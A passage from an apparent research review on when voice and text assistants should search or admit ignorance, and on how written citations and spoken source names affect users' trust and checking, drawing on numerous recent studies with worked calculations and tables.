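That changes if searching is less reliable or mistakes are more serious. When a search is right less than 77.5% of the time, it is worth less than no answer. If a wrong answer loses 9 points, as it might when the question is about a drug dose, even a search that is right 90% of the time is worth 0.9 − 0.9 − 0.1 = −0.1. Unless the assistant is already more than 90% sure of the dose, it should say it doesn't know and send the user to a pharmacist.

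Admitting ignorance can also be useful after a search. Suppose again that a wrong answer loses 3 points, and that 10 in 100 searches don't produce the right answer. If the assistant recognises 6 of those failures and says it couldn't find out, only 4 searches lead to a wrong answer, and the average value of searching rises from 0.5 to 0.9 − (3 × 0.04) − 0.1 = 0.68.

The rule depends on the assistant's confidence being accurate. The overconfident assistant in the earlier calibration example was right only 65% of the time when it claimed to be 90% sure. Because 90% is above the threshold, it would answer from memory and score −0.4 points on average, whereas searching would score 0.5.

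### When to ask first

When a search is worthwhile, the assistant can say "let me check" and search, or first ask "shall I search?" Suppose the extra turn lowers every user's score by 0.05 points. Asking spares users who would say no an unwanted search, but doesn't help those who would say yes, since they get the same search either way. If *n* is the share of users who would say no and *h* is the number of points by which an unwanted search would lower each of their scores, asking is worthwhile when *n* × *h* is more than 0.05.

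| Type of search | Cost of an unwanted search | Ask if more than this share would say no |
|---|---|---|
| Quick search for a public fact | 0.1 | 50% |
| Slow search | 0.25 | 20% |
| Search that shares something private | 1 | 5% |

If someone asks what time a restaurant closes and the assistant doesn't know, it should say "I don't know, let me check" and search, because almost everyone would want the answer and an unwanted search would waste only a few seconds. If someone asks about an embarrassing symptom and the assistant would have to send the question to another company, it should ask before searching, even if only one user in ten would refuse.

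If the assistant asks before searching but misses one "yes" in ten and gives up, users who wanted the search lose another 0.05 points on average, a tenth of the search's value. When nearly everyone would say yes, this doubles the average loss from asking.

A user could also give permission once, through a setting like the one in older versions of Siri. This removes the extra turn, but it works less well on a shared speaker, where one person's permission would also cover questions from guests and children. The assistant could apply the setting to ordinary facts and still ask before searching for anything private.

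The calculation leaves out any effect of the offer on trust. Users might trust an assistant more because it lets them decide, or they might think it is making them do unnecessary work. Researchers could test this by having one group hear "I don't know, let me check" and another hear "I don't know, shall I search?", then giving both groups the same answers, some of them wrong, to see which group relies more on the wrong ones.

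## Why references raise trust

References often raise people's trust a little, but all the evidence here comes from written answers, mostly with numbered citations, links or icons.

A reference could raise trust by letting the user check the answer, as when a driver looks up a restaurant's closing time on its website. The source's reputation could also make the answer more believable, so that someone who would doubt a chatbot about a drug dose believes it when it cites a well-known hospital. Or the reference could suggest care. People who give references have usually looked something up, and a user may assume the same of an assistant, whatever its references are.

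These explanations lead to different predictions about bad references, meaning ones that are irrelevant or invented.

| Why the reference matters | Bad reference, user doesn't look | Bad reference, user looks |
|---|---|---|
| It allows checking | No gain in trust | Trust falls |
| It lends a reputation | Trust rises if the user sees a respected name | Trust falls if the user notices the mismatch |
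| It is a sign of care | Trust rises as much as with a good reference | The gain disappears, or trust falls |

Being able to check a source might also reassure people who never do, since an assistant with something to hide seems unlikely to invite inspection. For these people, the reference would serve as a sign of care, because their trust doesn't depend on what the source contains.

### Trusting a number in brackets

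In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 people each type ten questions of their own into a website. GPT-4 wrote the answers, which the researchers cut to three sentences. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations, depending on the participant's group. Some participants got relevant citations, which the researchers found by searching the web for the text of the answer, so even these pages were not the answer's source. Others got random citations taken from earlier participants' questions.

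| Citations | Average trust (1–10) | Answers rated |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.73 | 1,064 |
| One | 8.10 | 959 |
| Five | 8.17 | 1,017 |

Both groups given citations trusted the answers significantly more than the group given none, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. The increases were small, at less than a fifth of a standard deviation.

Participants saw only a number in brackets. The web address appeared when they moved the mouse over it, which they did for about 10% of the answers with citations. For the rest, they couldn't check the source or even recognise its name. People who looked tended to give lower ratings, so the increase must have come mainly from answers whose citations they hadn't inspected. The most likely explanation is that participants took the citations as a sign of care.

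Ding and colleagues prefer to explain the effect as social proof, the tendency to follow what other people do or endorse. On this view, a citation raises trust by showing that some source backs the answer. But readers can learn only that a source exists from a bare number, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Answers with citations also took slightly longer to appear because of the extra search, and the delay may have made readers think the system was doing research.

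Ding and colleagues report that trust rose even when the citations were random, but their figures support this only weakly. After adjusting for participants' backgrounds, they estimate that a citation raised trust by 0.39 points, and that this gain was 0.27 points smaller if the citation was random. Random citations therefore raised trust by about 0.13 points compared with no citations. The two estimates each have a standard error of about 0.09, so a difference this small could easily be chance.

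The lower ratings for random citations are puzzling, because nobody could tell a random citation from a relevant one without checking it. If the whole gap came from the 10% of answers that people checked, ratings for those answers would have to differ by about 2.7 points. Checked answers with random citations averaged 7.55, so those with relevant citations would have had to average more than 10, the top of the scale. Seeing one random citation might have lowered a participant's later ratings, but Ding and colleagues found no sign of that.

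Part of the gap is therefore probably chance. The analysis treated ten ratings from one person as if they came from ten different people, even though some people rate more generously than others. This makes all the results, including the main one, look more certain than they are.

### Doubt and checking

Ding and colleagues describe trust as falling when participants checked citations, as though checking caused the drop, but the theory they started from suggests that the distrust came first. The philosopher Annette Baier argued that trusting someone involves not monitoring them, so a customer who trusts a mechanic doesn't stand over the repair. On this view, someone who already doubts an answer will check its source, then rate the answer low because of that earlier doubt.

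The data don't establish whether checking references lowered trust or low trust led people to check. Participants could look at a reference before they rated the answer, so an irrelevant web address could have lowered the rating. A difficult question could also have led people both to check and to give a low rating. And since participants chose when to check, those who did may have been more sceptical to begin with.

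People who checked a random citation did not rate the next few answers significantly lower, so finding it doesn't seem to have damaged their trust in the chatbot. They also didn't trust the answer itself significantly less than answers with no citations (7.55 compared with 7.73). Checking a bad reference seems to have removed the trust it added, without doing further harm. But with only 193 checked answers, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

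*Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, by Sohn, Hong and Park, reports a much stronger reaction in a pilot study. After viewing the source, participants accepted about 58% of answers with a matching citation and 16% of those with an unrelated one. The researchers decided which citations would match, so this difference is better evidence that what people find in a source affects whether they rely on the answer. But the study had only six participants, who were answering quiz questions and had a "View Source" button. A proper test would randomly assign who looks at the source.

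### Wrong links and honest warnings

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested references on a larger scale. They first ran about 12,000 search queries in seven countries to measure how often people encounter AI-written answers. To measure trust, they then ran a preregistered experiment on a large sample of Americans. Links raised trust in AI search even when they were wrong or invented.

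The idea that people trust references because they can check them can't easily explain why invented links raise trust, since an invented link can't confirm an answer. People may see a link as a sign of care. They may also trust the answer because of the named source's reputation, as even an invented link can include a respected name.

Li and Aral also tried highlighting passages to show how confident the AI was in them. This made people less willing to trust or share the answers, whether the confidence shown was high or low. Because even a false link raised trust, a company that chose its features by trust ratings would keep the links and drop the highlighting.

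Raising trust could be a mistake. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025), people who used a search tool based on a language model relied too much on its wrong answers. In a second experiment, colour-coded highlighting helped people notice the errors and make more accurate decisions. But marking uncertain words increased agreement with the AI in Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment, which measured different things.

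### When people already have an opinion

References may raise trust less when an answer touches on strongly held beliefs. In a 2025 experiment, 66 Americans who called themselves liberal or conservative saw screenshots of chatbot answers on six divisive subjects, including abortion, gun laws and immigration. The researchers had told the chatbot to answer as a liberal, a moderate or a conservative, with either three citations or none.

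Citations did not significantly affect trust in the chatbot's competence or morality, whether the answer confirmed the participant's beliefs, contradicted them or took a moderate position. Agreement mattered much more. On a seven-point scale, trust in the chatbot's competence was about 0.55 points higher, and trust in its morality about 0.97 points higher, when the answer confirmed the participant's beliefs than when it contradicted them. Participants trusted the chatbot almost as much when it gave a moderate answer as when it confirmed their beliefs.

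Citations did not raise trust in answers that participants disliked. If an answer borrows the reputation of its sources, this could be because participants did not respect those sources. But citations did not raise trust in answers participants liked, either. The experiment was small enough that it could have missed an effect like the one Ding and colleagues found, so the two results don't really conflict. Ding and colleagues' participants rated answers to political questions somewhat higher, perhaps because they phrased those questions in a way that invited the answer they wanted.

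References also had little effect on everyday questions in a far larger experiment. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 American adults one chatbot answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some answers were wrong. The wrong drug answer, for example, gave a starting dose of 500 mg instead of 100 mg. Beneath the answer, participants saw source icons, a statement of the AI's confidence, both, or neither.

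People who saw source icons trusted the chatbot significantly more than people who saw its confidence as a percentage (by about 0.16 standard deviations), but not significantly more than people who saw only the answer. Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the icons and confidence statements no longer made a significant difference. Participants then trusted the chatbot about 1.9 standard deviations more when it was right than when it was wrong.

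Like the political experiment, this one used screenshots, so participants could not open the sources. Just seeing references had little effect. People may have become used to them. Warren and colleagues collected their data in June 2025, more than a year after Ding and colleagues, and by then the main chatbots commonly gave sources.

Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight AI users aged 16 to 29, several of whom took sources as evidence that the AI had gathered information. One said a link made it seem as if "they actually went in and did research", which makes the link a sign of care. The interviewees also knew the limits of this sign. One had followed links to websites that didn't exist, and another admitted to skipping the sources when in a rush.

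### How many references, and which ones?

Ding and colleagues' participants saw a fixed number of citations and had nothing to compare them with. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected about 12,000 votes from people who put a question to two unnamed AI systems, compared the answers side by side and chose the one they preferred. People tended to prefer answers with more citations, although answer length had a stronger influence.

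To see whether the citations' relevance mattered, Miroyan and colleagues had an AI model compare claims with the pages cited for them in about 800 conversations. Users' preferences were linked almost equally to citations that supported the claim (0.285 on the researchers' scale) and irrelevant ones (0.273), as we would expect if users took citations as a sign of care. These are correlations, though, and a system that cites more pages may also write better answers. Users were also choosing the answer they preferred, and might have chosen differently if asked which one they trusted.

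Researchers judging answers about scientific literature were more discerning. In *SciArena* (2025), a similar comparison of AI systems, they clearly preferred citations that were relevant and supported the text, and the number of citations influenced them less. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 12,249 of these comparisons, allowing for the length and content of the answers. An answer with one standard deviation more citations was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win, and one that drew on a wider variety of sources was 1.8 points more likely.

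In a second set of only 169 comparisons, Hou and colleagues found that expert judges also marked down answers whose citations didn't match the list of references. Perhaps people see references as a sign of care mainly when they can't easily judge them. The experts knew the literature and had access to the cited papers, so extra citations gave them more to find fault with.

Search Arena's users somewhat favoured answers that cited technical sites, community blogs and social media such as TikTok, and somewhat disfavoured those that cited Wikipedia. Miroyan and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia articles are often too broad for the question or too old for news. Users may therefore have cared more about how well a source suited the question than about its general reputation.

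None of these studies changed only the name of the source, so the effect of reputation remains uncertain. Reputation could matter more in speech, where a reference such as "according to the restaurant's website" always names the source.

### References that are easy to inspect

Checking has the best support as an explanation where people can easily see the evidence. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) describes citations that link a chatbot's claims about data to the steps of its analysis, shown in a floating window. People who saw these citations tended to rate correct claims as more accurate, and incorrect ones as less accurate, than people who saw no explanation. If the citations had worked as a sign of care, they would have raised both ratings. Reputation can't have played any part, because there was no outside source.

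Incorrect claims seemed more accurate when explained with computer code than with a citation, presumably because most people find code harder to inspect.

Ordinary sources can also help. According to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a later experiment by Kim and colleagues linked source citations to less reliance on wrong answers, whereas explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Warren and colleagues add that Kim's participants who checked the sources were better at deciding when to rely on the AI, though they still accepted some wrong answers.

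The layout of a page can encourage people to look at sources. In *Seeing to Think?*, He and Liu (2026) compared four ways of displaying sources to 372 people who wrote short essays on public policy with a chatbot's help. One layout used a sidebar to show each source's details beside the passage that cited it. As the number of citations grew, people with the sidebar scored higher for critical thinking than people with the other layouts. But participants had to cite at least four sources to finish the task, which gave them a reason to look at the sources that someone asking about a closing time doesn't have.

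### What the extra trust is worth

The best explanation for the average rise in trust is that people take a reference as a sign of care, because trust rises even when they don't look at the source and sometimes when the source is wrong. Checking the source has a different and more useful effect, because it leads people to believe right answers more and wrong ones less.

A calculation shows why it matters whether users check the references. Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, 80 of them right, and users act on 70% of both the right and the wrong ones. If the assistant added references that nobody checked, users would act on 80% of both. If users did check them, they would act on 80% of the right answers but only 30% of the wrong ones. Acting on a right answer gains 1 point, and acting on a wrong one loses 3 points, or 9 for something like a drug dose.

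| | No references | References nobody checks | References people check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers used, out of 80 | 56 | 64 | 64 |
| Wrong answers used, out of 20 | 14 | 16 | 6 |
| All answers used, out of 100 | 70 | 80 | 70 |
| Score if a wrong answer loses 3 points | 14 | 16 | 46 |
| Score if a wrong answer loses 9 points | −70 | −80 | 10 |

References that users don't check lead them to act on eight more right answers and two more wrong ones. If a right answer gains 1 point, these references help overall as long as a wrong answer loses less than 4. If the assistant were right only half the time, users would act on five more of each, and the references would do harm whenever a wrong answer lost more than 1 point. Whether the added trust is good therefore depends on how accurate the assistant is and how much its mistakes matter.

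References that people check give much better results at either penalty, even though users act on 70 answers, the same number as with no references. As with well-placed hedges, the improvement would not show up in a count of how often people follow the assistant.

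## Whether people check references and what they find

Being able to check references protects people only if they look at them, the source shows whether the answer is right, and they act on what they find. The evidence on all three comes from written answers.

### How often people look

*Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Pew Research Center study of Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above the search results. Users clicked on a source cited in the summary in only 1% of visits, and they clicked on ordinary results about half as often as when there was no summary. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) describes a randomised field experiment in which the summaries reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38% without making users more satisfied.

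People seem to look at references more often when asked to judge an answer. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, had 12 undergraduates use nine AI systems and evaluate the accuracy of the answers, without mentioning references. The rates at which students hovered over references and clicked on them were highest on ChatGPT, at only about 22% and 12%. Satisfaction was still mostly above 4 out of 5, even for systems with less accurate references.

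The main paper does not specify whether the rates are shares of answers or of references, so it is hard to tell how much the students checked. ChatGPT gave an average of 9.5 references per answer. If the students clicked on 12% of those, they opened about one source per answer, which would be fairly diligent.

Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem (2026) ran a larger experiment, reported in *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust*, in which 57 people read a simulated conversation with an AI agent about coffee and heart health. One of the agent's three answers contained an error. Each answer had two links to accurate information, and participants earned a small bonus for every true-or-false question they later got right. Even so, 38 of the 57 (67%) clicked no links. One participant said the point of a chatbot was "to get information in one place". Another didn't open the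 links but was satisfied because the agent had provided them.

Clicks don't capture all checking, because people can verify an answer without using its references. Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least once a month, and about 95% said they verified some answers but not all. Common methods included searching online and reviewing the AI's sources. This result is compatible with Pew's figure, because even someone who checks one answer in a hundred verifies some answers.

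### How often the source supports the answer

According to *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), Wu and colleagues found in 2025 that the cited sources did not fully support 50% to 90% of responses from seven language models. About 30% of individual statements from GPT-4o with web search lacked support.

More recent studies have focused on Google's summaries. Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and split the resulting summaries into 98,020 claims. The cited pages contradicted 4.1% of the claims and did not address another 7.0%.

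The AI company Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews in late 2025 and again in early 2026. It used one AI model to judge whether each answer was correct and another to judge whether the sources supported each sentence. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that accuracy improved when Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, but the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%.

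In the newest measurement, *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026. They used a program to compare the statements in Google's summaries with the pages cited for them, and it found support for 47.1%. The program was stricter than human judges, and correcting for this raised the estimate to 56.7%, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Factual claims with no citation made up 20.8% of all statements.

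| Study | Answers tested | Not supported by the cited pages |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Google summaries, trending searches | 11% of claims |
| Oumi | Google summaries with Gemini 3 | 56% of correct answers, at least in part |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Google summaries, health questions | About 43% of cited statements |

The figures differ partly because the studies counted different things. In Xu and colleagues' study, 89% of claims were supported. At that rate, an answer with ten claims would have a 31% chance of being fully supported, assuming the chances are independent. The questions also differed. Agnoli and colleagues used realistic health questions averaging 44 words, and answers to the more complex ones were less well supported. A short question about a closing time is probably more like a trending search than a detailed medical question.

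A reference can also fail because the model didn't use it. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested small open models that were given passages but sometimes answered from memory. When the four larger models used the passages, they usually cited a correct one. But they also added citations to between 89% and 100% of their claims from memory, even though the test was set up so that the passages could not support those claims. This was about the same rate as for claims taken from the passages, so a citation did not show where the answer had come from.

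### What a bad reference says about the answer

An answer can be right even if its source doesn't support it. If 90 out of 100 answers are right and 56% of those lack full support from their sources, a user who rejects every answer without full support will reject about 50 right ones. When a reference doesn't confirm an answer, the user has reason to look further, but not to assume the answer is wrong.

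Agnoli and colleagues found no relationship between how well a summary's sources supported it and how well it met physician-written criteria for accuracy and completeness. Summaries without sources scored about as well as those with sources (40.4% compared with 39.2%). However, 89% of the accuracy points the summaries lost were for omissions, which have no citations to check. The result therefore doesn't show that unsupported statements are as likely to be true as supported ones.

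How often a chatbot cites sources isn't a reliable guide to its accuracy either. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), GPT-5 cited sources in 97.8% of its responses and was accurate 85.0% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro cited sources in 84.7% and was accurate 93.7% of the time. The study compared only six models, so it could have missed a moderate relationship between citation rate and accuracy.

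A source can also support a wrong answer, as an outdated restaurant listing would. The source's reputation may not help much, because Xu and colleagues found little relationship between a cited website's credibility and whether it supported the claim. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) used a detection tool on pages cited by four AI search engines and found that about 16% appeared to be AI-generated. Such a page isn't necessarily wrong, but it may repeat another model's mistake.

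### What checking changes

Expressing doubt can lead people to check sources. In the six-person pilot study by Sohn and colleagues, participants opened the source for 70% of answers that began with "I'm not sure" and 30% of those that didn't. The doubt also made them accept fewer answers.

| Citation | Accepted without words of doubt | Accepted with words of doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the answer | 63.3% | 56.7% |
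| Unrelated to the answer | 60.0% | 50.0% |

With doubt, participants accepted six fewer answers out of 60 when the citation was unrelated and four fewer out of 60 when it matched. This difference of two answers is far too small to support Sohn and colleagues' conclusion that doubt mainly reduced acceptance when the citation was unrelated. Half of the answers were wrong whichever citation they had, so participants who rejected an answer with an unrelated citation were not necessarily rejecting a wrong answer.

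These totals are also hard to reconcile with the pilot's much larger difference in acceptance between matching and unrelated citations among people who had viewed the source. If both sets of figures are right, participants who didn't check the source accepted almost all the answers with unrelated citations but only about 62% of those with matching ones, even though they should have had no way to tell the two apart. The increase in checking is easier to believe than the exact effect on acceptance.

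If doubt does prompt people to check answers, adding search to an assistant could make them less likely to check, even though it gives them references. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini used 40% less tentative language, such as "maybe" and "perhaps", when it searched the web than when it answered from memory.

What people see when they check also matters. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had 162 people judge whether an AI had correctly extracted facts from three articles about threatened animals. Each person judged 15 answers, about 30% of which were wrong. One group could open the full article, a second saw the three passages that best matched the answer, and a third saw another AI's explanation of whether the answer was correct. The last two rows of the table are estimates calculated from the published averages.

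| Measure | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Correct judgements | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Trust in the AI's answers (1–7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Right answers accepted | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers caught | 74% | 81% | 41% |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but the kinds of mistakes people made differed greatly. Those who read AI explanations trusted the AI most. They accepted nearly every right answer but missed more than half of the wrong ones. If a right answer gains 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, 100 answers would be worth about 40 points with the full article, 42 with passages and 15 with explanations.

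People given passages took about 13 seconds less per judgement than people given the full article. For simple facts, such as where a study took place, the groups were about equally accurate. For lists and summaries, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with AI explanations. They were also somewhat more accurate than people with passages, but not significantly. A closing time is a simple fact, so one passage should usually be enough to check it.

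Irons and colleagues excluded articles for which participants had hardly used the supporting material, so their results show what happens when people check but not how many would check unprompted.

In Warren and colleagues' experiment with screenshots, participants who judged answers without checking them rated right answers only slightly more accurate than wrong ones (3.78 compared with 3.63 out of 5). Among those who saw a statement of the AI's confidence, the stated level affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was right, even though the researchers had assigned high and low confidence at random.

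The researchers then told participants whether the answer was right, as a perfect check would. This widened the gap in trust between right and wrong answers from 0.08 to 1.9 standard deviations. Opening a source would probably have a smaller effect, because the reader has to find the relevant part and decide what it means. But people do change their minds when they learn that an answer is wrong.

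### Is occasional checking enough?

A defender of references could reply that not everyone has to check them. Hardly anyone looks up every footnote in a book, but the few readers who do can expose a false one. People can also check only when a mistake would be serious.

The first part of this reply works better for books than for AI answers. Suppose 1,000 people receive the same wrong answer with a source that contradicts it, and 80% of those who open the source reject the answer. If 1% open it, as in Pew's study, eight people avoid the mistake. If a third open it, as in Degachi and colleagues' experiment, about 267 do. To avoid the mistake, everyone else would need a warning from someone who had opened the source.

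Unlike a book's footnotes, the references that AI systems give differ from person to person. When Huang and colleagues put the same 11,000 questions to several systems, the 100 websites that GPT-4o-mini cited most overlapped by only 24% with those that Google's summaries cited most. Ouyang and Narechania found that even the number of references could change when they asked the same system the same question again. A user who finds a bad reference may therefore be unable to warn others about the answers they will see.

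That user could still report the problem to the company, which might correct it for everyone. Audits like Agnoli and colleagues' also let a few people check references on behalf of many. But users can learn from an audit only how often a system's references fail, not which of its current answers to doubt.

The second part of the reply is stronger, because checking everything would waste time. Suppose an answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, and a check catches 80% of wrong answers but also leads the user to reject 5% of right ones. If accepting a right answer gains 1 point and accepting a wrong one loses 3, checking gains an average of (0.1 × 0.8 × 3) − (0.9 × 0.05 × 1) = 0.195 points, before subtracting the effort of checking. If a wrong answer loses 9 points, as it might for a drug dose, the gain is 0.675. If it loses only 1, the gain is 0.035, so checking is hardly worth the effort.

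Some people say they take the stakes into account. In Warren and colleagues' survey, 38.9% said they double-checked because a subject was important or high-stakes. More wanted to know when an AI lacked confidence in its health advice (79%) than in role-playing or games (42%). But two-thirds of Degachi and colleagues' participants opened no links about heart health, though their own health was not at risk and the bonus was tiny.

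References may also be missing when users most need them. In Agnoli and colleagues' study, 17.6% of the summaries for high-risk questions cited no sources, compared with 6.4% for low-risk ones, though the gap was smaller for shorter questions. Users also have to think about the stakes to judge whether an answer needs checking. Someone asking about a drug dose probably will, but a driver may not realise that a restaurant's closing time was worth checking until they have made a long trip and found it closed.

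### Making checks easier

People should check references more often when checking is easier, since it is worthwhile only if the benefit outweighs the effort. The eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed tended to prefer sources that opened inside the conversation to ones in a pop-up. They also liked excerpts, and one said these showed "exactly which part was taken from the source". The students in Ouyang and Narechania's study hovered over references more often than they clicked on them, so more people would probably see the relevant sentence if it appeared in a preview than if they had to click a link.

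A quoted excerpt has to be genuine. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested how often models backed up clinical claims with word-for-word quotations that passed an automatic check. By the strictest measure, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 did so for about 98% of their claims, Claude Haiku 4.5 for 50% and GPT-4.1-mini for 34%. A program can confirm that the quoted words appear in the source, but the reader still has to judge whether they support the claim.

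An assistant can also check its references before anyone sees them. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026), AI systems often overstated how closely an existing paper matched a research question. Independent checks rejected 26 of 38 claims that a paper was a near match. When the systems checked the papers themselves, they rejected 21 of the 26 wrong claims and kept 9 of the 12 right ones. Dropping the claims the systems rejected would have raised the share that were right from 32% to 64%, without any effort from the reader. Because people missed so many errors when they had AI explanations, it would be safer to use such checks to remove bad references than to tell users that an AI judged an answer correct.

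Getting people to open more source pages may not help. Degachi and colleagues gave their agent either a friendly style, with emojis and jokes, or a scientific one. They report that participants viewed source pages more often with the friendly agent, but the style made no significant difference to how often they agreed with the agent or how accurate their answers were. Most participants viewed no source pages, while four viewed them more than 20 times each, so the increase in page views may depend on a few people.

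If a driver asks what time a restaurant closes, a text assistant could show the line from the restaurant's website that gives tonight's hours, along with the page's date. If the page is old or the assistant found conflicting times, it could add "I'm not sure" to encourage the driver to look. The driver could then spot last year's hours in a second or two without opening the website.

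## Naming sources in spoken answers

A text assistant can show a source beside its answer, where readers can ignore it. A smart speaker has to say the source aloud, so everyone has to listen to it, and they usually hear only a name. Findings about written citations may therefore not apply to speech. Spoken sources have been studied less, but two experiments changed only which source an answer named, a comparison missing from the research on written citations.

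### One answer, heard once

Someone who looks up a closing time on a screen may notice that two results disagree. Gaiser and Utz (2024), in *Is Hearing Really Believing?*, point out that a smart speaker usually reads out only one result, so the user relies more on the assistant to choose well.

In a lab study by Stigall, older adults searched for various kinds of information with a tablet and a smart speaker. They found the speaker generally easy and efficient for simple information, but less useful for in-depth information. The tablet seemed to give them more control over how much they found and in what form.

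Listeners also can't go back over a sentence. Utz's *Hearing or Reading* describes an experiment in which people received information about appendicitis. The information listed the most common symptoms, then contradicted itself by saying that about 80% of patients don't have the typical symptoms. People noticed contradictions and errors like this less often when they heard them than when they read them. Utz gives no figures for the size of the difference.

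Naming sources also takes time. At 150 words a minute, "The Taco Bell on Glenwood closes at 11:30 tonight" takes about four seconds to say, and "according to its website" adds only 1.6 seconds. But the written answers that Ouyang and Narechania collected from ChatGPT averaged 9.5 references each. At four words per reference, reading them all out would take about 15 seconds, almost four times as long as the answer. A spoken answer therefore has room for one source, or perhaps two.

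### Spoken answers with and without a source

Gaiser and Utz ran the same online experiment twice, with 399 and then 398 people living in Germany. They told participants that the answers came from a new search engine or a new smart speaker. One group read six answers laid out like search results, and the other heard the same words in Alexa's voice. Three of the answers were accurate and three contained false information, such as advice to feed a wolf if you meet one.

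The researchers randomly varied whether each answer named a trustworthy source (such as an official authority or public broadcaster), a less trustworthy one (such as a lifestyle magazine or question-and-answer site), or no source. Participants rated how authentic, believable and accurate each answer was on a scale of 1 to 7. The table gives the average of these ratings.

| Answers | Text, first experiment | Speech, first experiment | Text, second experiment | Speech, second experiment |
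|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy source | 5.65 | 5.80 | 5.60 | 5.81 |
| Less trustworthy source | 5.30 | 5.40 | 5.44 | 5.53 |
| No source | 5.37 | 5.79 | 5.58 | 5.91 |
| Accurate | 5.73 | 5.85 | 5.84 | 5.94 |
| False | 5.16 | 5.48 | 5.24 | 5.56 |

(Two pairs of figures are calculated. Those for less trustworthy sources in the second experiment come from the overall averages. Those for accurate answers in the first come from the statistical model, because the published averages for them don't fit the overall ones.)

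Listeners rated spoken answers that named a trustworthy source no more credible than answers that named no source. Naming a less trustworthy source lowered credibility by about 0.4 points. Listeners evidently hear the source and consider its reputation, but treat an answer with no source as though it had a good one. Each participant heard all three kinds of answer, so they knew the speaker sometimes named its sources, but they still didn't mark down the answers without one.

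An answer with a trustworthy source was no more credible to listeners than one with no source, which counts against the idea that they take a source as a sign of care. The source's reputation explains the results better, although its main effect was to make answers from untrustworthy sources less credible.

Whether listeners and readers treat a missing source differently is less certain. In the first experiment, leaving out the source lowered credibility in text about as much as naming a poor one. This effect did not recur in the second experiment, and the difference between speech and text was no longer significant (p = 0.17). One table for the second experiment lists a significant difference, but it also gives the first experiment's number of participants, so it probably contains an error.

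The results cast doubt on the claim that naming sources earns trust. If 70% of an assistant's answers came from trustworthy sources and the rest from less trustworthy ones, the average credibility of its spoken answers, based on the first experiment's figures, would be 5.68 if it named every source and 5.79 if it named none. A company that only wanted its speaker to sound credible would leave the sources out, but its customers would then not know when an answer came from a less trustworthy source such as a lifestyle magazine.

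Speech also raised the credibility of false answers by 0.32 points in both experiments, compared with about 0.1 points for accurate answers. This difference was significant both times, unlike the result for missing sources.

A source's reputation mattered more to people who had little interest in the topic, at least in the first experiment. Gaiser and Utz had expected this, because people who don't want to think hard about an answer can judge it by where it came from. The less interested people's ratings also separated accurate answers from false ones more clearly than those of interested people, which was the opposite of what Gaiser and Utz had expected. Perhaps people who cared about a topic skimmed the answers because they thought they already knew about it.

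All these effects are fairly small. The overall difference between speech and text was about a quarter of a standard deviation. Some of that difference may come from the product rather than the voice, since one group believed it was judging a search engine and the other a smart speaker. Participants also gave the recordings their full attention. Someone cooking dinner might miss the source, or be even less critical of the answer.

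### Why people believe a voice

Utz suggests two reasons why people find speech more credible. First, a humanlike voice makes them feel they are dealing with an intelligent being, and in conversation people usually assume that what they hear is true without asking for a source. Second, speech is harder to process, so people are more likely to miss inconsistencies.

The experiment in *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024) helps to separate these explanations because every participant could read the answers. In the experiment, 2,165 Americans aged 18 to 90 asked a simulated language model 20 set questions about health, careers, medications, travel and cooking. Some participants only read the replies, while others also heard a synthetic voice read them aloud.

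People who heard the voice rated the replies as more accurate, even though they could reread them as easily as everyone else. The difficulty of processing speech doesn't explain this general rise in credibility well, so the conversational explanation looks better. But the experiment didn't compare true replies with false ones, so difficulty could still be why people miss errors in speech.

The voice did not change how trustworthy people found the system overall, how risky they thought a wrong answer would be, or whether they said they would check the answer elsewhere. A questionnaire about trust in the assistant could therefore miss a voice's effect on how readily people believe its answers.

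The researchers also varied whether replies began with "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found". The wording had no overall effect on perceived accuracy. "I" made answers about medications seem more accurate and less risky, but had the opposite effect on answers about careers. The researchers speculate that "I" made the assistant sound like an expert on medications but like someone giving a personal opinion on careers. Participants may also have stopped noticing a phrase that opened every reply.

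Both versions mention a search without naming a source. If listeners see looking something up as a sign of care, "Here's what I found" might make an answer more believable while giving them no way to judge it. The experiment can't test this, because every reply began with one of the two versions.

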